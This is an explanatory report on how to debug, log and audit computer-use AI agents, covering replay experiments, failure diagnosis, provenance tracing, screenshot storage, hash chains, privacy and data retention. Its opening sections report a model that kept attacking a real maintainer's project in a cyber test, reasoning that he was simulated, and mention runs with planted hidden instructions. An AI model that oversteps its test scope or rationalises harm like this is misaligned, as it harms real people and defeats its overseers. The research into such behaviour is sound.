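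In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, which was not mainly a screenshot study, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restored the run to the point just before the model submitted the code. They then added up to 16 clarifications to the text summary that had replaced the run's earlier turns. The clarifications suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the model was on the real internet. They ran 25 samples at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. A simulator with no internet access supplied the results of the model's commands, so the replays couldn't harm anyone.

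The clarifications had no visible effect on the attack. With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 continued it in 25 of 25 samples, although with so few samples the true rate could be somewhat under 90%. The researchers also stopped the model at the same point and asked it about the maintainer and the scope of the test. After about four clarifications, it usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. These answers show that the model could use the new information. Without them, the researchers could not have ruled out that it had simply overlooked the clarifications.

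When the researchers added a section that said "DO NOT ATTACK", the model continued the attack in 3 of 25 samples, an effect of 0.88. An explicit prohibition usually stopped the attack, but facts that should have led the model to the same conclusion didn't.

These results are strong evidence against the explanation that Mythos 5 attacked only because it lacked information. Järviniemi and colleagues think it engaged in "motivated reasoning", reaching whatever conclusion let it continue with the task. As evidence, they list 15 kinds of bad argument that the models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers also have such files. All the bad arguments they found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. This pattern fits motivated reasoning, but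 the replay tested that explanation less directly than the first. The researchers suspect that training rewarded completing tasks at the expense of sound reasoning, but acknowledge that their evidence for this is indirect.

Asking a model what it thinks is a poor substitute for replaying its actions. Five other models also often continued an attack that they described as harmful when asked. The answers also depended on the question's wording. When asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, including Mythos 5, showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

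The replay wasn't an exact copy of the incident. The original summary used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people, and the researchers replaced these with neutral terms even in the version without clarifications. They also left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis because it too often suspected it was in a simulation. In a separate set of simulated tests, it stated in 89% of runs that the results of its commands were fabricated. A model that recognises a replay may act differently, and the same could happen with edited screenshots.

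In its own replays, Anthropic changed the model. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the run, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The situation alone therefore doesn't explain the attack. Each replay started from a point the original run had already reached, so the 83% doesn't measure how often Mythos 5 attacks in general. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions of any kind in nine of the 43 original runs.

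### Finding the part of the screen that mattered

A developer who doesn't know which element to change can have a program search the screenshot. The simplest method, occlusion, covers one patch of the image at a time, replays the step, and measures how far the probability of the logged action falls. A 1280×720 screenshot contains 144 patches of 80×80 pixels, so taking 20 samples per patch requires 2,880 samples. With an openly available model, the program can instead compute the probability directly, once per patch.

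Other methods, such as attention maps and gradient maps, use the model's internal calculations. A gradient map shows how much a tiny change to each pixel would alter the model's score for the click. Both methods need access to those calculations, which customers of commercial models generally don't have.

All of these maps are easy to overinterpret. To click "Accept all", a model has to locate the button, so a map will probably highlight it whatever the reason for the click. GUI-Actor uses attention to pick the squares it clicks on, so its attention shows where it clicked but explains little about why. A more informative map shows which regions make "Accept all" more likely relative to "Necessary only". If the banner stands out on that map, it is a good candidate for the developer to test in a replay.

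A map can also be wrong about what influenced the model, and developers can test for this in several ways:

- Cover the regions that the map ranks highest, and separately cover random regions of the same total size. If the map is right, covering the high-ranked regions should change the action more often.
- Scramble the model's parameters, which destroys what it has learned, and draw the map again. The new map should look different. Some well-known methods fail this test on models that classify photographs, because their maps mostly trace the edges of objects in the picture.
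- Add a cue that is known to change the action, and check whether the map highlights it. The marks in Rahimiakbar and colleagues' pictures would suit this test. A map that highlighted only the coloured shape would have missed the main influence.

Covering one patch at a time has the same weakness as removing one cue at a time. When researchers erased single objects from photographs, the models' top answers rarely changed, so an occlusion map of such a photograph could be almost blank even though the answer depended on the picture.

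### Diagnosing a failed run and trying again

Replay tests one step, but a long run may contain dozens of steps that could have caused its failure. In the paperback order, the late delivery date appears on the postage page, many steps before the confirmation. A reviewer has to find the step where the agent chose the wrong postage before replaying it.

*CUADebug* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that searches for such steps. A model works backwards from the end of a failed run and chooses which steps to inspect. For each step, it receives the frames from before and after the action, the action itself and the agent's reasoning. It stops at the earliest step that introduces a new mistake, then reports the step, the type of error, the evidence and what the agent should have done instead.

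To test the diagnoses, annotators identified the causes of 204 failed OSWorld runs. They attributed 110 to faulty reasoning or planning, 36 to misreading the screen, 25 to missing a target or operating it wrongly, and 13 to problems with the computer or the benchmark. The other 20 fitted none of these categories. Two annotators working separately usually agreed on where a run went wrong, choosing the same step in 85.8% of runs.

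The program was much less accurate. These are its results with Gemini 2.5 Pro on 144 failed runs by Claude 4.5 Sonnet, alongside those of the same model diagnosing each run in one pass:

| Match with the annotators | One pass | CUADebug |
|---|---|---|
| Exact step | 20.8% | 29.2% |
| Within two steps | 38.2% | 47.9% |
| Exact step and type of error | 11.1% | 19.4% |

CUADebug could open the screenshots around any step, while the one-pass version received only the last few. The two also differed in other ways, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from comparing pairs of frames.

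Zhang and colleagues then gave the diagnoses to the agent and had it try again. The agent restarted just before the mistake in one experiment and continued from step 51, after its original 50-step limit, in the other.

| What the agent received | Tasks completed after restarting before the mistake | Tasks completed after continuing from step 51 |
|---|---|---|
| The history of the run | 13.89% | 12.50% |
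| Its own diagnosis | 15.28% | 13.89% |
| CUADebug's diagnosis | 28.47% | 21.53% |
| CUADebug's diagnosis and notes from earlier failures | 29.86% | 25.69% |
| The annotators' diagnosis | 31.94% | 29.17% |

The agent's own diagnosis barely helped, while CUADebug's roughly doubled the number of completed tasks. With notes from earlier failures, the restarted agent fixed the original mistake in 67 of the 144 runs but completed only 43 tasks, so fixing that mistake often wasn't enough to complete the task.

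A successful second attempt doesn't prove that the diagnosis was right, though. In the restart experiment, CUADebug's diagnoses helped nearly as much as the annotators', although they named the right step less than a third of the time. Some of the wrong diagnoses were probably close enough to be useful, and others may have contained good general advice, such as checking that a dialog has closed. About one in seven failed runs also succeeded on a second attempt without a diagnosis.

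The restart experiment also changed several things at once. The agent received a summary of the run, a diagnosis and a suggested correction, and annotators chose the restart point in every row except the third. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat the experiment as a comparison of combined changes. The experiment from step 51 is better controlled because every version started from the same point. To test whether one mistake caused a failure, a developer could correct only that step, leave the agent's instructions unchanged and rerun the remaining steps many times. Correcting a different step in another set of runs would show whether the choice of step mattered.

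### Tracing what entered the context

Some causes of an action aren't on the screen when the agent acts. Suppose the museum user had begun the session by telling the agent to refuse tracking cookies, but a later summary of the early turns left this out. The screenshots around the click would look the same, and a replay that altered the banner wouldn't reveal the omission. Such losses may be common. Shah and Kathrotia cite a benchmark on which the methods for shortening an agent's history kept on average only 17% of the user's constraints.

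Their remedy is for the harness to write a record every time it moves information, such as when it adds a screenshot to the context, summarises old turns, saves something to memory or carries out an action. Each record is tamper-evident and includes where the content came from, how far to trust it and links to the earlier content it draws on. After a failure, a program follows these links backwards from the harmful action to the step where the fault entered.

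Shah and Kathrotia tested this on 120 runs in which they had planted faults, 20 of each of six kinds. In some, a page contained hidden instructions. In others, a summary dropped one of the user's constraints, or the harness reused an old approval after going back to an earlier point. They measured how often the program found the exact step responsible:

| What the log contained | Correct step found |
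|---|---|
| Ordinary trace of the agent's activity | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% |
| Full records of each transfer | 98.3% |
| Full records, without the links to earlier content | 48.3% |
| Full records, without approvals and server data | 65.0% |
| Full records, without what each summary kept or dropped | 83.3% |

The 98.3% may not generalize because Shah and Kathrotia built both the faults and the logging scheme. They knew where information could go wrong, designed a record for each of those places, and then planted faults there. The experiment shows that ordinary logs lack the information needed to trace such faults, but not how often the full records would identify the cause of a failure nobody had anticipated. The lower rows are more informative because they show which fields the tracing depended on. Removing the links between pieces of content hurt tracing the most.

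The records also show where information went, but not whether it influenced the model. In the museum run, a reviewer could use them to confirm that the banner's text reached the model, that it came from the website rather than the user, and that no instruction from the user was lost. Finding out whether the text changed the click would still require a replay.

Applying the method to screenshots is harder, and Shah and Kathrotia discuss this but report no test of it. A web page arrives as text with a known source, but one screenshot can combine the museum's text, an advert and a desktop notification. A program given only the pixels can find these regions but has no record of who wrote them. To label their sources, the harness would have to match each region to the page's structure or to the operating system's list of windows. Otherwise, it would have to treat the whole screen as untrusted.

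## Which images should be kept, and at what cost?

A developer who wants to replay the museum agent's click on "Accept all" needs the screenshot at the size the model received it and the rest of the model's input. A bookshop customer who wants to know whether the site accepted a new address may need only the last image. In May 2026, Anthropic advised developers to log the agent's full sequence of actions, with a screenshot at each step, to detect odd behaviour, investigate failures and improve their systems. Developers still have to decide which version of each screenshot to save, what to save with it and when to delete it.

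### What to save for each step

Suppose the bookshop runs on a 2560×1440 display and the harness halves each screenshot before sending it. A useful record of the click on Save might look like this:

| What to save | Example | What it lets a reviewer check |
|---|---|---|
| The exact image sent to the model, and any zoom images | s4 at 1280×720 | what the model could have read |
| A full-size image of the whole display | s4 at 2560×1440 | what was on the screen, including small text and menus outside the page |
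| The time of each capture and of the action | s4 at 14:03:07.0, click at 14:03:13.5, s5 at 14:03:16.5 | how long the screen had to change before and after the click |
| The action, the scale and the position on the display | (640, 455), scale 0.5, (1280, 910) | where the click landed |
| The model, its settings and its standing instructions | the model's exact version and the prompt | whether a developer can replay the step |
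| What the harness had removed or summarised | "s0 and s1 removed" | whether the model still had something it saw earlier |

The full-size image, the times and the position mostly help show what happened. The image sent to the model, the settings and the list of removals are more useful for finding out why. A reviewer also needs the original request to judge whether the result was what the user wanted. If the harness doesn't shrink its screenshots, one file can serve as both images.

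Shah and Kathrotia would also record which approval authorised an action and how many times the harness has used it. If a customer approves one order and the harness retries after an error, it could buy the book twice on the same approval, and the count would reveal this. Existing logs often lack such details. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that ran logs of agent activity through a monitoring program. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, which is partly why the program flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs.

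### Why a past screen can't be captured again

A harness usually can't recreate a screenshot it has deleted, though it can often rerun a command that listed some files. The screen in s4 depended on the bookshop's data at that moment, the customer's login and the text the agent had just typed. Clicking Save then closed the form. If someone opens the form now, it will contain the new address as saved data, which doesn't show what the agent submitted. Prices, adverts and notifications may have changed too.

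A snapshot of a virtual machine can restore the local windows and files, but not the earlier state of the bookshop's server. The harness therefore has to save the image at the time of capture, before anyone knows whether the step will matter.

A screenshot can stay on disk after it is removed from the model's context. Shah and Kathrotia cite a harness that saves every frame and returns a limited selection to the model. Agents using it completed more OSWorld tasks than agents that relied on text summaries of earlier steps, so a saved history can help the agent as well as the reviewer.

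### Storage and ways to reduce it

If each step has two images averaging 300 kilobytes, a run of 1,000 steps takes up

1,000 × 2 × 300 KB = 600,000 KB, or about 600 MB.

A thousand text records of 512 bytes each take up about half a megabyte, less than a thousandth of the space the images need. The records in Shah and Kathrotia's tests averaged 524 bytes. They contain mostly hashes, labels and pointers, so saving the full prompts and reasoning would take more space.

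If storage costs two cents per gigabyte per month, keeping the 600 MB of images from one run costs about a cent a month. A company with a million such runs a day would add 600 terabytes of images daily, and each day's images would cost about $12,000 a month to store.

There are several ways to keep less. The sizes below assume crops of 320×320 pixels from 1280×720 screenshots, and 20 consequential actions, such as payments and deletions, in the run:

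| What the harness keeps | Size for 1,000 steps | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Every frame, at both sizes | 600 MB | anything that happened between captures |
| Exact changes from one frame to the next | depends on how much the screen changes | nothing, unless an earlier file is damaged |
| Crops around each action, before and after | about 67 MB | notices and changes elsewhere on the screen |
| Both sizes of the frames before and after the 20 consequential actions | 24 MB | the earlier steps that led to those actions |

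Keeping only the changes suits screens because much of a screen repeats. In *StreamEmbed*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) divided screen recordings into small blocks and found that 67% to 77% of them either matched a neighbour or hadn't changed since the previous screenshot, compared with 6% to 19% in ordinary video. The files won't necessarily shrink by that much, because normal image compression already removes much of the repetition within a single screenshot.

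A program has to rebuild each frame from the last full image and all the changes since, so one damaged file can spoil every frame until the next full image. Saving full images regularly limits the damage. The program that saves the changes also shouldn't ignore small ones. StreamEmbed, which is designed for search rather than archiving, treats a block as unchanged if no colour value in it has changed by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. That threshold could miss a button turning slightly greyer when it becomes inactive.

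If the harness discards a frame because it is identical to the previous one, the harness should record that it did so. Otherwise, a reviewer can't tell whether a click had no visible effect or the harness captured no frame after it.

Keeping only the frames around consequential actions saves the most space but is the riskiest choice. In the paperback order, it would probably lose the postage page with the late delivery date. The harness may also miss a consequential action, because a click that makes a payment looks like any other click in the model's output.

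The best compromise for most developers is probably to keep every frame for a limited period, then delete all but those around consequential actions. That period has to be long enough for users to notice a problem. A user whose billing address an agent changed by mistake may not find out until the next statement arrives. If anyone has questioned a run, the developer should keep all of its frames.

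### What a chain of hashes can prove

A log is weak evidence if someone could have edited it afterwards. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file, and changing even one pixel produces a different code. In a hash chain, every record includes the hash of the record before it:

hₙ = H(record n, hₙ₋₁)

H is the hash function, and record n contains the hashes of that step's images. If the agent typed "41 Mill Lane" and someone later edits image s4 to read "14 Mill Lane", the image no longer matches the hash in its record. If the editor changes that record too, the record no longer matches the hash stored in the next one, so hiding the edit would mean changing every later record in the log.

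Someone who controls the whole log can change a record and recalculate every later hash. They can also cut off the last few records, because the shorter chain is still valid. To guard against this, the harness can regularly send the latest hash somewhere that person can't change it. Shah and Kathrotia cite the Agent Flight Recorder, which can publish its hashes on a public ledger. On artificial test data, it detected edited, deleted and reordered records, and typically took about 48 microseconds to log an event.

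A valid chain doesn't prove that the log is complete, because it protects only the steps that the harness recorded. Shah and Kathrotia assume that the harness is trustworthy, and they acknowledge that an agent might act through a channel that the harness doesn't log.

The images may also be inaccurate. If the harness captured s5 before the page had finished loading, or filed a before frame as an after frame, the hashes will still match, because a matching hash shows only that the file hasn't changed since the harness recorded its hash.

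### Private information in the images

A screenshot copies everything in the captured area, including information the task didn't need. The bookshop's account page might show past orders, part of a card number and the addresses of relatives who have received gifts. A capture of the whole desktop might add an open email, or a message from a colleague who never agreed to be recorded. The full-size image is often the most useful to a reviewer, but it also exposes the most private information.

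A password usually appears on the screen as dots, but the harness may log it in plain text as part of the typing action. Anthropic tells developers to put the username and password in the prompt if Claude needs to log in, so the saved prompt contains them too. Blurring the login form in the images wouldn't remove the password from the action log or the prompt.

OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a safer arrangement. The user enters the password in a separate form that sends it directly to the remote browser, so the model doesn't receive it and ChatGPT doesn't store it. An earlier product, now discontinued, stopped taking screenshots while the user controlled the browser, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*. This leaves a gap in the visual log, so a reviewer might attribute a setting the user changed during that time to the agent.

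Redaction (covering or removing private details) can also remove evidence the reviewer needs. If a program blacks out every address in the bookshop's images, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent typed 14 or 41 Mill Lane. If it blacks out the text of emails, it may hide a planted instruction that steered the agent.

A program can partly solve this by replacing each address with a label calculated from the address and a secret key. The same address always gets the same label, so a reviewer can see whether the address in the request matches the one on the account page. This works for exact text that the program has read correctly, but not for whole images, because a label calculated from an image can't show a reviewer where a button was or what a notice said.

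Shah and Kathrotia recommend encrypting the full content that reviewers may need, or restricting access to it. A developer could use redacted copies for routine reviews and let a few people open the originals when a dispute depends on a redacted detail. The record must include the hashes of both versions. Deleting the original later doesn't break the hash chain, because the chain contains only a hash of the original.

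Replacing images with text doesn't make a record private. OpenAI's Chronicle captured a person's screen so that the company's assistant could remember what the person had been doing. While it was running, the program deleted captures older than six hours, according to OpenAI's *Chronicle*. In August 2026, OpenAI replaced it with Computer History, which records clicks, typing and switches between apps instead of screenshots, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's New Computer History Feature*. The new program keeps temporary event files for up to 48 hours, as IT Brief New Zealand reports, and turns them into unencrypted summaries that stay on the computer until the user deletes them.

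Computer History records a person's activity, but the same trade-off applies to an agent's log. A list of events takes less space than screenshots and leaves out whatever else was on the screen, though it can still contain private messages that someone typed. It also can't show a reviewer a warning that appeared beside the button the agent clicked.

### How long providers keep screenshots

Developers can delete their own images, but the model's provider may still have copies. These are the main terms in late 2026:

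| Service | What the provider keeps | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Claude API, most models | no prompts or outputs by default | not applicable |
| Claude API, Fable and Mythos versions 5 to 5.2 | prompts and outputs | at least 30 days |
| OpenAI API, abuse logs | may include prompts and responses | up to 30 days by default |
| OpenAI API, stored responses | response data | at least 30 days, unless the developer turns storage off |
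| ChatGPT's cloud browser | information from websites used in the task | depends on the user's data settings |
| ChatGPT agent (discontinued) | chats and screenshots | until the user deletes the chat, then up to 90 days |

Anthropic's *API and data retention* and a separate Anthropic support page set out Claude's data retention terms. The 30-day rule covers Anthropic's most capable models, and developers normally can't opt out. A developer who uses Claude Fable 5.2 to work through customer records can therefore expect copies of those screens to be kept outside their own systems for a month. On Amazon's and Google's platforms, the copies stay within the cloud provider's systems.

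Anthropic and OpenAI both offer arrangements under which they normally keep nothing, with some exceptions. Anthropic may keep inputs and outputs for up to two years if its safety systems flag them. OpenAI scans images, specifically including those from computer use, for child sexual abuse material and keeps any suspected image for manual review.

For ordinary users, deleting a chat may not delete every image. OpenAI's *Data retention in the ChatGPT macOS app* says the company schedules deleted chats for permanent deletion within 30 days, with some exceptions. Files the user saved separately can remain unless they delete those too.

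The provider's copy is a poor substitute for the developer's own log. It contains at most what the harness sent, so it lacks the full-size image, and the provider may delete it before anyone notices a problem. Workplace records vary in how long they are kept and what they contain. Transcripts of local Claude Code and Cowork sessions that an organisation can access through Anthropic's Compliance API are kept for six years by default. The equivalent logs for the discontinued ChatGPT agent contained conversations but not individual actions.

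### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, identify major changes to the system, and monitor it in use. Companies that supply or use such systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law, particularly data protection law, requires otherwise.

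These duties depend on what the agent is used for. An agent that orders a paperback isn't high-risk, but one that screens job applicants on a recruitment website probably is. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

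The Act requires records of events but doesn't mention screenshots. It comes closest to requiring images for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, whose logs must include the input that produced a match. For a recruitment agent, a text log of actions, times and results could satisfy Article 12, although screenshots would make it easier to see why an applicant was rejected. A company can't rely on a provider's 30-day copies to meet the six-month minimum.

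### Searching a long history

A reviewer with tens of thousands of screenshots needs a way to find the relevant ones. The simplest tools extract the text from each image and search it. They can find the checkbox label "use as billing address too", but the text doesn't show whether the box was ticked.

StreamEmbed instead uses a model to turn each screenshot into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The same model turns the reviewer's question into an embedding, and StreamEmbed returns the screenshots whose embeddings are most similar to it. To save time, StreamEmbed skips image blocks that repeat their neighbours and reuses earlier calculations for blocks that haven't changed.

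Ko and colleagues tested it with 10,426 questions about 184 hours of screen history. Two histories came from office workers, and the third came from GPT-6.1 Sol carrying out 184 tasks, which the researchers divided into 787 smaller ones. The scores show how much of the relevant work each method found, counting a task as found if at least one of its screenshots was among the first ten results:

| What the program searched | Agent | First worker | Second worker | Time to process a screenshot |
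|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text read from the images (best version) | 53.2% | 78.6% | 78.7% | 0.62–0.69 s |
| Full screenshots | 58.2% | 83.4% | 84.5% | 2.33–2.34 s |
| Screenshots, with StreamEmbed | 57.6% | 82.1% | 83.3% | 0.63–0.84 s |

StreamEmbed was nearly as accurate as searching full screenshots and took about a third of the time on a rented cloud computer with an Apple M2 Pro chip. In a simulated year of screenshots, taken every five seconds for eight hours a day, its index needed 0.13 gigabytes of memory, and more detailed embeddings took up another 8.6 gigabytes on disk. The 2.1 million screenshots themselves would take up about 630 gigabytes at 300 kilobytes each.

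The scores for the agent's history are much lower than those for the workers, even though the scoring was lenient. A task in that history had 71 screenshots on average, and finding any one of them counted as a hit, so a reviewer might still have to look through the rest for the decisive moment.

Questions that required evidence from several tasks were harder still, and StreamEmbed found only 39.0% of the evidence for them in the agent's history. A reviewer who asks how many times the agent changed an address and finds one case shouldn't conclude that it happened only once. Counting is easier in the text log, if the harness recorded every action and everything the agent typed.
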